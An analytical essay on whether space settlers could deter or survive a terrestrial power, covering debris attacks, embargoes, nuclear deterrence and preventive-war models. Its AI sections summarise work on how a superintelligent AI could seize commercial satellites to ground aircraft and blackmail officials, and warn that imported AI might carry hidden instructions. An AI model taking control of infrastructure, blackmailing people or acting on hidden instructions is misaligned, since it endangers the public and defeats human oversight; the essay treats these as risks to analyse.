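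Hitting a chosen satellite takes a guided weapon, because even a large satellite is a tiny target. Settlers who ran their own cargo ships would have most of the skills needed, since a ship that can meet a space station can also be steered into one. But destroying a few satellites would barely affect a constellation as large as Starlink.

The settlers might instead threaten to fill part of Earth orbit with debris by hitting satellites with material thrown from the Moon. The lasting debris would come from the broken satellites, whose pieces would keep circling Earth. The lunar material would pass through low orbit in minutes and then burn up or swing back out into space. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites at a height of about 860 kilometres and left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. Most of them were still in orbit a decade later.

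Traces of air bring down most debris below about 500 kilometres within several years, but debris above 800 kilometres can stay up for more than a century. A determined attack could therefore make some useful orbits dangerous for generations. Fragments could also hit other satellites and produce more debris, in a slow chain reaction named after the NASA scientist Donald Kessler.

This would be a serious economic threat, but it would do little to disarm the power on Earth. A rocket bound for the Moon crosses the most crowded altitudes in minutes, so its operators could accept the risk. Tankers could refuel it at 200 or 300 kilometres, where the debris clears quickly. The power on Earth could lose many of its satellites and still be able to launch projectiles at the settlement.

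Debris would also harm every other country with satellites, including any that had been supplying the settlers. Jamming radio signals would do less damage, and the settlers could stop at any time. But a transmitter on the Moon is about 700 times as far from Earth's surface as a satellite 550 kilometres up, so it would need about half a million times the power to produce an equally strong signal on the ground.

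### Withholding exports

Settlers who sold something valuable to Earth could impose an embargo of their own. Their leverage would depend on how much Earth needed the product and how soon it could find another source.

The Confederate states made a similar bet in 1861. Southern planters held back their cotton, expecting that Britain, which bought most of its supply from them, would have to take their side. But British merchants had large stocks and later bought more from India and Egypt. Mill workers in Lancashire suffered badly, but Britain never recognised the Confederacy.

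Energy might give settlers more influence. The solar power satellites that O'Neill wanted to build from lunar ore would send electricity to Earth continuously, and Earth could not easily store months of it. But settlers would have to supply a very large amount to gain that influence. The RAND report mentions a 1977 proposal for a 5-gigawatt system. The world now uses about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so supplying a tenth of that would take about 70 such systems.

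The settlers might not control the electricity even then, because the satellites would be in Earth orbit, within reach of the terrestrial power. If the settlers only built and repaired the satellites, a labor strike would take effect slowly, as parts wore out and were not replaced. The same is true of the satellites that SpaceX hopes to make on the Moon. Customers on Earth would have years to open their own factories.

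A refusal to trade can hurt the settlers before it hurts Earth. A town that imports its processors and medicines needs income to pay for them, and its customers can respond with an embargo. If the town has enough spare parts for two years and Earth has enough lunar products for five, the town will probably have to give in. Settlers could improve their position by selling to several rival countries and cutting off only one, though that country might buy the goods from the others.

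### What each stage could use

| Means | Dependent outpost | Town | Self-sufficient society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld exports | Little effect | Effective if Earth has no other source | Could continue for years |
| Attacks on satellites | A few, using visiting ships | Yes, in small numbers | Yes, in large numbers |
| Mass driver | Only if someone on Earth supplied it | Perhaps one, easily destroyed | Several, with repairs |
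| Nuclear warheads | No | Unlikely | Possible |
| Very fast, heavy ships | No | No | Possible with new engines |
| Asteroids | No | No | Possible after long practice |

An outpost's residents might seize a visiting ship and use it against a satellite or space station, but they would then be attacking the people who send their food. Their most useful threat may be to stop work or damage the equipment, which could cost the owners billions. But the owners could stop sending supplies and later fly in a new crew.

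A town would have more to threaten with, but its best weapons would depend on imports from the enemy: electronics for the mass driver and engine parts for the ships. An embargo would therefore weaken the settlers' forces as well as their life support. The town would also have few launch sites, all visible from orbit.

Nuclear weapons would probably matter more to a self-sufficient society than asteroids or heavy ships. Globus, Founders Pledge and the RAND team all consider them better weapons than asteroids. A warhead weighing a few hundred kilograms can release as much energy as the 1,000-tonne ship at 30 kilometres per second, and settlers could hide it in a tunnel or keep it on a ship that moved about. Unlike a mass driver, a scattered force of them could survive a first attack. Building the weapons would break the Outer Space Treaty if the settlers were bound by it. It would also take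 specialised industry and several years, during which the power on Earth might discover the work and strike first.

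## What artificial intelligence adds to each side

Settlers who tried to build warheads in secret would need skilled workers, spare industrial capacity and a hidden site. Advanced AI could do the skilled work and perhaps provide the industrial capacity, but it would also help a power on Earth find the site.

AI in late 2026 is far better at office work than at factory work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November that public models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. Most of these tasks involve software. Robots have improved more slowly, and nobody has built a factory that can copy itself. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would extend tools that armed forces already have, while self-copying industry is an extrapolation from current technology.

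### What armed forces use in 2026

Much of the military AI connected with space runs on the ground, where it analyzes satellite images. *AI takeover using space assets* (2026), an essay on how a hostile AI might exploit satellites, describes the American system Project Maven. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets, with a tenth of the analysts the job would once have needed.

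Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) reports that the Secure World Foundation, an American institute, has found a trend towards "bodyguard" satellites, which shadow and defend valuable ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites* describes a European project, with a budget of only $6.5 million over three years, for an autonomous bodyguard satellite that could respond to a threat "with a robot or laser". Japan plans to launch a prototype by 2029, and India announced a test flight for 2026. Chinese satellites have made increasingly sophisticated close approaches in geosynchronous orbit, according to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*.

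All these satellites work within about 36,000 kilometres of Earth's surface, where a signal can go up and back in a quarter of a second, so none of them has to operate for long without contact with its controllers.

### Weapons that decide on the spot

A weapon aimed at a fixed town needs little supervision. DART steered itself for the four hours before it hit Dimorphos, 11 million kilometres from Earth. Light delay is a bigger handicap in a blockade at Mars, but an AI on the patrol ship could decide whether to fire on a freighter without waiting for Earth.

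A patrol ship without a crew could also wait out the two years between launch windows, because it needs no food, air or journey home. A landing force without people would be lighter for the same reasons. Under the earlier assumptions, 100 soldiers and their ship would need about 840 tonnes of propellant to reach the Moon from low Earth orbit. A hundred armed robots weighing 100 kilograms each, in a ship of the same proportions, would need about 84 tonnes, which one tanker flight could deliver.

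If robots could also run the settlement, capturing it would become much easier. Human troops need the residents' engineers to keep the air plant working, which gives the engineers some power over them. Robots that could run the plant, or work in a vacuum, would remove that power. An attacker could then let out the air, kill everyone and still have a working mine. No robots can do this yet, but robots that could would weaken one of the settlers' best protections, which is that a wrecked town is worth little to an attacker.

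AI doesn't make a journey shorter or save propellant. In *AI in Outer Space* (2026), an interview by Tejas Bharadwaj of Carnegie India, the space law specialist Almudena Azcárate Ortega objects to calling satellites' movements "dogfighting". The movements are generally slow and predictable, and a manoeuvre can take days, so a faster decision may gain very little. Around the Moon, where signals take 1.3 seconds each way, controllers on Earth could direct most operations themselves.

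Azcárate Ortega also warns that operators can see an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not how it reached its decision. She thinks a person may still need to be at least "on the loop", meaning able to supervise and step in. Nobody on Earth could do that in time for a ship at Mars. The power on Earth would have to station officers nearby and supply them, or let a machine decide whom to kill. If the machine destroyed a neutral country's passenger ship by mistake, the power might be drawn into a wider war.

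Settlers have less need than an attacker on Earth for weapons that operate autonomously, because their own people are close enough to control them. But a town of 1,000 can't spare many people to watch radar screens, and nobody can sort real projectiles from decoys by hand in the last minute before impact. AI could do both jobs, though this would help only if the settlers had built enough interceptors.

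### Finding what settlers hide

AI can help work out what a town's tunnels are for, which a photograph doesn't show, by combining many kinds of evidence. According to *AI takeover using space assets*, the best commercial satellites photograph details 30 centimetres across, and radar can measure ground movements of a few millimetres through darkness and cloud. Other sensors identify materials or locate radio transmitters. The essay estimates that 500 satellites could photograph nearly all of Earth about every six hours. Mars has little more than a quarter of Earth's surface area, and most of it would be empty, so a much smaller fleet could watch every settlement there.

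An AI that compared each new picture with the previous one would detect freshly dug soil, a new antenna, or the radiators that even a hidden plant would need in the open. Settlers could disguise the plant as ordinary industry or mislead the observer by running heaters in empty tunnels. But they would have to keep up the deception for years, and one informant could expose it.

The settlers have to spot projectiles that are cold and dark. Software can add many images together along each path an object might be following, so that a dot too faint to see in one image stands out. In principle, combining 10,000 images reveals objects 100 times fainter than a single image can, which means about ten times further away. That would extend the warning of a projectile from one day to about ten on the slowest route to Mars, and from five hours to about two days on the 90-day route. The method requires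 trying an enormous number of possible paths, which computers do well.

A power on Earth would have far more telescopes and computers than the settlers, but better tracking may still help the settlers more, because it gives them time to prepare an interception or evacuate the target area. The exception is a settlement that depends on secrecy, such as one hiding warheads.

### Attacks on software

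An AI that can find flaws in software could attack a settlement without launching anything. Satellites are already poorly protected. The Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) reports that the European Space Agency's computers have suffered major breaches and that some communications satellites don't encrypt their data. Azcárate Ortega describes how someone could make a satellite hit another one by feeding false data to the AI that steers it, though she knows of no case of this happening.

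*AI takeover using space assets* examines how much power a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at mental work, could gain if it controlled only hundreds of commercial satellites. The essay concludes that the AI could ground aircraft, disrupt telephone networks and blackmail officials, but could not keep control for long. People on Earth could repair their equipment and switch to other systems, while the AI couldn't replace any satellites they destroyed. A complete failure of GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, roughly a tenth of the daily cost of the COVID-19 pandemic. Settlers who hacked Earth's satellites would face the same limits.

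The essay's reasoning is much less reassuring when the target is a settlement. It attributes the weakness of space systems partly to hardware that is remote, expensive and hard to replace, as an air plant on Mars would be. Settlers could protect the plant by giving it simple controllers with no outside connection. An AI imported from Earth would be harder to check, because its developers might have hidden instructions in it. If settlers let such an AI run their machinery, they could lose control of their air without noticing until the conflict began.

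### How AI could weaken an embargo

AI could supply some of the specialists that a small settlement lacks. Binder (2026) estimates in *AI industrial takeoff* that one server with eight AI chips could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. The estimate assumes human-level software, which doesn't yet exist, and a mid-range figure for the brain's computing power. If the true figure is at the high end of the plausible range, one server would replace about one worker.

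Such a server needs about 12 kilowatts of electricity. Turyshev's settlement of 1,000 people uses 11.8 megawatts, almost the same per person. If Binder's central estimate is right, a settlement could add the work of a hundred specialists for the electricity that one more resident would use, without having to feed or house them.

Knowledge is also difficult to blockade. In 2024 NASA sent data by laser at 25 megabits per second across 226 million kilometres, about the average distance to Mars. At that rate, sympathisers on Earth could transmit an AI model of a trillion bytes in under four days. The chips to run it would have to be shipped, so an embargo would take effect as the settlers' servers wore out. They would then lose the AI that did their engineering at the same time as they lost spare parts for their air plant.

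### Factories that copy themselves

Robots that could build more robots would matter far more than either side's weapons, because both sides could then produce many more weapons. Binder, a physicist by training, calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow with today's production methods. He uses American government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Steel requires ore and electricity, machines require steel, and factories require machines. Adding up all these requirements gives the fastest rate at which the equipment can reproduce itself.

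Binder estimates a doubling about once a year, or about every two years if people consume a moderate share of the output. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, a doubling would still be possible in just over two years. One reader objected that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year could be difficult with current technology and might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment required, but had not studied the question in detail.

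In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a slower start, with rapid industrial growth beginning after rapid progress in AI and proceeding more slowly. They report that the world's stock of robots last took six years to double. They think AI could first raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers better and moving more of them into manual jobs. This stage would strongly favour Earth, which has billions of workers.

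Settlers have one advantage in Binder's model. The American economy has too many services and too little heavy industry to grow at the maximum rate, and would take several years to change. A settlement designed around mines and machine shops could skip most of that transition. But the model includes 398 industries, and a settlement would have to bring or replace every one that its supply chain depends on.

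Even a small gap in what the settlers could make would leave them open to an embargo. Suppose a factory with 1,000 tonnes of equipment doubles in size every year and makes 99 per cent of each new machine by mass. It imports 10 tonnes of parts in the first year and 5,120 tonnes, or about 50 Starship loads, in the tenth. Fast growth would make the settlement more dependent on Earth each year until it could make the last 1 per cent as well. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult self-copying space probes would be to build. The parts a factory can't make for itself account for much of that difficulty.

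### Stone's race for sunlight

Jordan Stone, listed as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, thinks that self-copying industry could let one actor take over the Solar System. He describes three successive chances to determine humanity's future. The first is control of Earth, through AI or self-copying machines. If nobody achieves that, the contest moves to the Sun's energy, and then to the rest of the galaxy. Stone estimates that about 70 per cent of the outcome will depend on the first, nearly all the rest on the second, and almost nothing on the third.

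The prize in the second stage is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A swarm would be valuable long before it was complete, because collectors that caught one-billionth of the Sun's light would receive about 19,000 times as much power as humanity now uses.

In Stone's model, a company or country mines asteroids, builds collectors from the metal and uses their power to mine more. After four years, the collectors cover about 80 times their original area, and after five years about 150 times. If the leader began with $500 million, a rival who started four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. Stone says the leader might pass for an ordinary mining company at first, but puts the chance of successfully hiding the project at only about 20 per cent.

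The growth rate in these figures slows. An 80-fold increase in four years is a doubling every seven or eight months, but the step from 80 to 150 is less than one doubling in a full year. The start date is also highly uncertain. Stone, relying partly on an unpublished model, suggests that construction could begin between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years. He started from a 2013 plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg to dismantle Mercury in about 36 years.

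One objection is that anyone able to build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth. If the rival's economy had also grown 80-fold in those four years, $40 billion would burden it no more than $500 million had at the start. Rivals would have good reason to keep up, and Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, includes the argument that competition makes restraint unstable. Another reader of Stone's work doubted that anyone could develop the missing technology discreetly, since it might take a larger effort than the Apollo programme.

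Another reply is that growth on Earth might settle the contest before anyone left. Stone accepts that this may be right, but points out that growth there will eventually reach limits, one of which is heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times that from the Sun. If energy use doubled six times, the waste heat would warm the planet about as much as the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Efficiency could postpone this, but an economy that doubled every year would probably have to move its heaviest industry into space within a decade or two.

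The power on Earth could make that move itself. It would already have the rockets, and a solar panel near Earth collects more than twice as much energy as one near Mars and nearly eight times as much as one near Ceres. Stone also fears that early sensors and autonomous interceptors could become permanent features of space. A power that installed them before the settlers had much industry could decide who was allowed to expand.

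### How large a head start would be enough?

A rough calculation shows what settlers would need in order to catch up with Earth. A city of 50,000 people as productive as the world average has 1/160,000 of Earth's economy, so it must double about 17.3 times more than Earth does:

years to catch up = 17.3 / (settlers' doublings per year − Earth's doublings per year)

| Settlers' economy doubles every | Earth's economy doubles every | Years to catch up |
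|---|---|---|
| Year | 23 years (3% annual growth) | 18 |
| Year | 2 years | 35 |
| Year | Year | Never |
| 6 months | Year | 17 |
| 3 months | Year | 6 |

If both economies double once a year, each year of head start halves the ratio of Earth's economy to the city's, but the ratio stays the same once Earth begins doubling too. Even Stone's 150-fold growth in five years would bring the city to only about 1/1,100 of Earth's economy. The city would need about 13 doublings from its original size, or nine if it began with a million people, to reach 1/17, the ratio at which the Moon and Earth could do each other equal harm in proportion to their size.

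The faster the settlers' industry doubles, the more they gain from any delay on Earth. If it doubles every three months, 13 doublings take just over three years. If the power on Earth noticed this growth just after a launch window to Mars had closed and waited for the next one, the settlers' industry could double more than eight times in the meantime, growing about 400-fold. This is the most favourable case for settlers, and it depends on machines far beyond any that exist. Settlers on the Moon would not have this protection, because an attack could arrive within days.

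Assuming equal doubling times may already favor the settlers. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers growth that accelerates as an economy gets larger. In that case, a country with less than half of world output cannot outgrow the others if those others trade with each other. A small settlement would start thousands of times below that threshold, while a power that dominated Earth might already be above it.

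### An AI that outranks the colony

A terrestrial power could avoid a race by controlling settlements before they grew. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) proposes something similar for other star systems. Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a superintelligent AI able to overrule the colony the probe founded. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and property.

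Forethought argues that the threat of punishment would achieve little between galaxies, because if one conquered another, neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years. It therefore wants to prevent the worst acts on the spot. It worries about colonies that waste resources in a race to claim more stars, cause suffering on an enormous scale or trigger a physical disaster that destroys everything around them, though nobody knows whether such a disaster is possible.

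The nightwatchman would monitor heavy industry and computing in its star system and prevent any other AI from becoming strong enough to resist it. It would stop any probe that didn't carry a copy of the nightwatchman. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies, and perhaps collect taxes. Otherwise the residents would govern themselves. Forethought adds that slow probes, or those without self-copying machinery, could leave without a nightwatchman, but nightwatchmen sent later might be unable to catch or defeat a colony that had left earlier.

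*A nightwatchman on every probe* says the plan should probably be opposed if nobody can guarantee that the AI would enforce only its narrow code. It also says that no present government should have this power, because the same surveillance could find political dissidents. It concedes that a bad code might last forever and that one fault could affect every colony with the same design. Using several designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. One reader of the paper would rather have humanity first expand tenfold at a time inside the Solar System and learn from the failures.

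The idea has several sources. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* makes a similar proposal and says that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering one in 2022. Forethought took its version from a passing remark in the space supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

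The supplement also discusses who should own resources in space, and considers distributing a tenth of them now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, people would receive claims they could sell, perhaps after a waiting period, and the wealthy would end up with most of them. The critic would ban such sales, and compares the plan with Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people sold their shares cheaply and a few owners gained control. Under any such system, settlers who reached an asteroid first might find that it already belonged to somebody on Earth.

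None of these proposals is a plan for governing Mars. Forethought cites an estimate that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, and a message reaches Mars in minutes. But in the age of sail, troops travelled as fast as letters. Soldiers sent to Mars would arrive long after a message, and their journey would take nearly three times as long as the voyage from London to Australia did.

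That gap gives a power on Earth a strong reason to install something like a nightwatchman closer to Earth. It could make one a condition of every launch licence and give it control of the settlement's air plant, landing pad and factories. The AI could then contain the settlers for decades without the food a human garrison would need. An AI with the narrow code that Forethought wants might also protect the settlers by stopping anyone from seizing their property. But if the power on Earth could rewrite the code by radio, it could use the AI to control settlers who had left to escape it.

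## Whether settlers could deter or outlast an attack

A power that can destroy a settlement may still leave it alone if it expects to lose more than it gains. Settlers who rely on deterrence by punishment need weapons that survive the first strike, an enemy who believes they would fire them, and enough destructive power to outweigh whatever the enemy wants. These conditions fit into one inequality:

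chance of survival × chance of use × harm + cost of attacking > gain

The two chances are that enough weapons survive the attack and that the settlers then use them. Harm, cost and gain must be in the same units, such as dollars. Every term is the attacker's own estimate, because the attacker decides whether to attack. If the left side is larger, the attack isn't worth making.

The figures in this table are invented to show how the inequality works. Money is in billions of dollars.

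| | Dependent outpost | Town | Industrial society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that weapons survive | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that settlers use them | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Harm to the attacker | 1 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Cost of attacking | 0.05 | 10 | 100 |
| Left side of the inequality | 0.1 | 40 | 4,100 |
| Gain from attacking | 1 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Does the threat deter? | No | Not quite | Yes |

The outpost might ram a satellite with a visiting ship, the town could spoil some satellite orbits, and the industrial society could hit a few cities with nuclear warheads. To deter the attack, the outpost would need a 95 per cent chance that its weapons survived and that it used them, which it has no realistic hope of reaching. The town needs an 8 per cent chance and has 6 per cent. A second launcher would be enough if it raised the weapons' chance of survival from 20 to 30 per cent. The industrial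 society needs 9 per cent and has 40 per cent, so its threat would work even if the attacker seriously doubted that it would use its weapons.

Deterrence has to work against every method the power could use, including an embargo, which costs far less than a bombardment. The power may also be less deterred by harm that would take two years to arrive from Mars.

Hiding the weapons may be the hardest part of deterring an attack. Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, recalls arguing in 1983 that satellites, seismic sensors and underwater microphones were making almost everything on Earth visible. Nuclear powers could keep a secure second-strike force only because the sea still hid their submarines. By 2016 he saw signs that better computing and cheap underwater drones were removing that protection too. Settlers on the Moon or Mars would have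 only tunnels to hide weapons in, and AI could help an enemy work out which tunnels held them.

### Why the threat is hard to believe

Suppose 50,000 settlers threaten to kill a million people on Earth unless the government there drops a tax. A million is about one in 8,000 of Earth's people, while the reply could kill every settler. The threat is credible only if the settlers would rather die than pay the tax. Threatening to kill more people doesn't help much, because it makes a devastating reply more certain, so the settlers are less likely to carry out the threat.

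A threat to retaliate would be easier to believe if the power had already destroyed most of the settlement, because the survivors would have little left to protect, though retaliating would save nobody. A retaliatory force might therefore deter extermination but not an embargo or a police raid. A careful power would take small steps, withholding one ship and then another, so that the settlers never had a reason to retaliate at the risk of their lives.

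Settlers are unlikely to deter an attack by announcing that they would fight. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), shows that governments have a reason to exaggerate their resolve, so their opponents ignore statements that a bluffing government could make just as easily. For example, in July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government has to do something that a less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance.

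War is the most destructive signal a settlement could send. Fearon suggests that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens may fight wars they expect to lose in order to earn a reputation for being hard to subdue. A town with one air plant can't take that risk, because it might not survive to benefit from the reputation.

Settlers would also have to decide how much to reveal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Japanese knew their army was better than the Russians believed. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about it, and the Japanese would have spoiled their plan by explaining how they expected to win. Similarly, a settlement could make its threat more believable by showing visitors its hidden launcher, but this would also make the launcher easier to destroy.

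To convince an enemy that retaliation would not depend on anyone's nerve, the settlers could build a system that fired automatically if the town went silent. Deudney, who was worried about missiles that fly too fast for anyone to think, coined the name D.E.A.D., for "destruction entrusted automatic devices", to describe weapons that leave humans out of the decision. With such a system, a broken antenna could start a war, and a power that discovered the system under construction would have a strong reason to attack before it was ready.

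### Cockell on shared fragility

Cockell is more hopeful. According to Nautilus, he suggests that fear of mutual destruction, which has so far prevented a third world war, could also keep the peace in space. Habitats are so easy to wreck that nobody living in one would want to start a war. He expects any colony on Mars to remain too fragile for war until people give the planet a breathable atmosphere.

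Interviewed by Britt in *Mutually Assured Destruction Will End Space War*, Cockell adds an economic reason for peace. People at the frontier will probably be there to supply something others need, so mistreating them would be foolish. If they have a grievance, they can refuse to run the oxygen machines, which pressures the authorities to settle before anyone suffocates.

This reasoning makes good sense when both sides are fragile, as with two neighboring habitats, or rulers and workers who breathe the same air. But nobody can let out Earth's air, and a government there that lost a town on the Moon would lose some revenue, not its life support. Al Globus, in The Space Review, likewise expects fragility to make settlers avoid "pointless provocations and chest-beating exercises", but when only one side is fragile, that caution mostly restrains the weaker side.

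Settlers would have a better chance of deterring an attack if the power on Earth had habitats of its own in space. Suppose 20,000 of its citizens lived a few hundred kilometres from a rebellious lunar town. The rebels could then threaten people as vulnerable as themselves without reaching a city on Earth. But the power could evacuate its citizens before attacking, and an evacuation from the Moon might take only weeks.

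Nautilus also reports Janne Korhonen's argument that aliens would be unwise to invade Earth unless they were certain of destroying humanity. A few survivors could repopulate the planet, learn from the invaders' technology and prepare their revenge, and neighbouring civilisations might join in. Survivors of an attack on a lunar town would be in a much worse position, because they would first need a working air plant. Korhonen's point about neighbours applies better to space settlements, because destroying one would alarm any others.

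### Attacking before the settlers grow strong

Even if a settlement is harmless today, a power on Earth may want to attack it because of what it could become. Fearon argues that preventive wars happen because a rising state cannot commit itself to future restraint. Settlers might sincerely promise never to use their growing strength to demand more. But once they were strong, they would have reason to ask for better terms, and no court or police force could hold them to the promise.

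Fearon turns this into a simple model in which the rising side's chance of winning a war increases once and then stays the same. The declining side does better to attack at once when

δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the settlers' chance of winning a war now and p₂ is their chance in the next period. The discount factor δ measures how much Earth values the next period compared with this one. The cost of war to Earth is c, measured in units of the value of everything in dispute for one period.

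If each period lasts ten years and δ is 0.7, Earth discounts the future by about 3.5 per cent a year. If the settlers' chance of winning would rise from 1 per cent to 30, the left side is 0.20, and war is worthwhile for Earth unless its losses would exceed 22 years' worth of everything in dispute. If their chance would rise only to 2 per cent, war stops being worthwhile once those losses exceed about five months' worth. The result depends mainly on how sharply power shifts, so settlers are much safer if their power grows slowly than if it grows suddenly.

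In the model, the settlers can give Earth everything it wants in the first period, but even that won't prevent war if power is going to shift far enough toward them. Earth could go to war without fearing an attack, because in Fearon's account the declining side fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later.

Advanced AI could make the shift much sharper by letting settlers' factories copy themselves. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states on Earth and finds a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence. A settlement close to a similar breakthrough would face the same danger and be far less able to defend itself.

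Fearon's remedy is for the rising side to limit or hand over some of the sources of its new strength. Settlers could accept inspectors, let Earth own part of their heavy industry, or keep buying their processors from Earth, though this last option would leave them open to an embargo. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some small islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Settlers might have the same fear if Earth demanded control of their landing pad. According to Powell (2006), the same mechanism drives such disputes and preventive war.

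Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but is more cautious himself. Fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to take risks in 1914, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself. Britain also didn't go to war to stop the United States from overtaking it. Britain's restraint is somewhat reassuring for settlers, but a war with the United States would have required enormous resources, while a war with a lunar town might require few.

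### Would a Mars colony invite a first strike?

A power can also attack because it fears the other side is about to. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. In his model, no peace can hold if the advantage of striking first is greater than the two sides' combined losses from war.

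For example, if Earth had a 90 per cent chance of winning if it struck first and a 60 per cent chance if the settlers did, the advantage of striking first would be 30 percentage points. Unless the two sides' combined losses from war were at least 30 per cent of the value of what they were disputing, one of them would always be tempted to attack.

Opponents of settling Mars have argued that slow communication would make the cultures of Earth and Mars drift apart, and then their technologies, until neither society could keep track of the other's weapons. Each would know only that the other might destroy it without warning, so sooner or later one would strike.

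Slow communication matters less than the argument implies. News of a published invention would reach the other planet within 22 minutes. A secret invention would stay secret until a spy found it, as on Earth. Rival countries already face most of this problem, and it has not driven them to destroy each other.

Another reply is that an attacker would lose the advantage of surprise, because the defenders might see a fleet months before it reached Mars. The attacker could still release thousands of warheads and decoys from one ship, timed to arrive together. It could also try to hide the ship or make it faster, but a faster ship needs a bigger burn, which is easier to see.

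Warning helps most if the defenders' weapons can move. Settlers on Mars could use months of warning to put missiles into orbit, but they couldn't move a mass driver or the plant that supplies their air. Settlers on the Moon would have a few days' warning at most.

Distance and warning therefore weaken the first-strike argument considerably when two planets have large, well-prepared forces, but much less when the settlement is a single town. They also don't remove the motive for preventive war, because a power that fears the settlers' growth has the same reason to attack whether or not the settlers can see the attack coming.

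Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often enough to start a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the value of attacking first, they didn't conclude that this made war inevitable. Such an advantage is dangerous because it leaves less room for compromise when a quarrel has some other cause.

### Making an attack not worth the trouble

Settlers who can't deter a power on Earth may still be able to wear it down or deny it what it wants. In *Invincible Mars*, a discussion on the New Mars website, forum member louis (2022) argues that even a small colony would be very hard to invade, because the colonists would have tens of thousands of tons of material while an expedition from Earth would struggle to bring more than a few hundred. In louis's view, a colony of 10,000 could defeat up to 1,000 invaders by attacking their power supply soon after they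 landed.

The argument is strongest when the invaders have to stay. If the earlier figures for settlers also apply to soldiers, each soldier waiting 26 months for the next launch window would need about 3.8 tonnes of supplies and spare parts, even with 90 per cent recycling. So 300 tonnes would support about 80 soldiers, not counting their weapons or housing. The invaders would have to capture the colony's air plant quickly and in working order.

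But a limit of a few hundred tonnes is doubtful, because the colony itself would have needed larger shipments. At 30 tonnes of equipment per settler, a town of 10,000 has 300,000 tonnes. If only a tenth of that came from Earth, spread evenly over ten launch windows, the ships could land 3,000 tonnes per window. The same fleet could support nearly 800 soldiers, and armed robots would need far less cargo. A power planning a war could also build more ships.

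The limit on mass also doesn't protect the colony from destruction, because a nuclear warhead weighs so little. louis thinks the colonists could intercept one before it reached the surface. They might, but a power able to send one warhead could probably send ten.

Spreading settlers across several shelters makes it more likely that some will survive an attack. Suppose each attack on a shelter has an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone inside. If all the settlers live in one shelter, there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody survives. With 20 shelters, each attacked once, the chance rises to about 99 per cent, provided that each attack succeeds or fails independently. An attacker who feared revenge would have to strike repeatedly and search the ruins afterwards.

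If a power wants to capture a settlement, the settlers' best protection may be that the settlement is worth much more intact than wrecked. Suppose a mine would bring the attacker $100 billion in working order and nothing if wrecked, and the attacker has a one in five chance of taking it undamaged. The expected gain is $20 billion, so an invasion that cost $25 billion would not be worthwhile. The settlers can lower the attacker's odds further by preparing to disable their own machinery, though the same preparations would help a saboteur. The settlement's value would not protect them from an enemy who only wanted to get rid of them.

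Some settlers might prefer to move further out, which would slow an attack without making it much more expensive. Of every 100 tonnes that leave low Earth orbit, about 17 could reach Jupiter on the route that needs the least fuel, compared with 36 for Mars, but the trip would take 2.7 years. Sunlight there is only a twenty-seventh as strong as at Earth, so the settlers would probably need nuclear power. They would also be far from anyone who could send spare parts, so only a nearly self-sufficient society could live there. A power worried about preventive war might find a quiet community near Jupiter more alarming than a town it could inspect, despite the distance.

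An ally on Earth could threaten immediate retaliation, which settlers on Mars cannot, but an attacker might not believe the threat. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked whether the United States would sacrifice New York to save Paris, and a town on Mars would have a weaker claim to an ally's protection than Paris had. The ally could make its threat more believable by having thousands of its own citizens live in the town. That would work only if the ally were strong enough to stand up to the dominant power and didn't later abandon the settlers in exchange for something it wanted more.

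### Independence or federation

A political agreement could remove the reason for fighting. louis wants Mars to become an independent republic as early as possible, with one government from which no settlement could secede. Earth would give up little by agreeing at the start, because a small colony isn't worth much. The agreement would also make clear that a later blockade was an attack on another country. Empires have sometimes given up control without a war, as Britain did when it gave Canada self-government in 1867 and full legislative independence in 1931.

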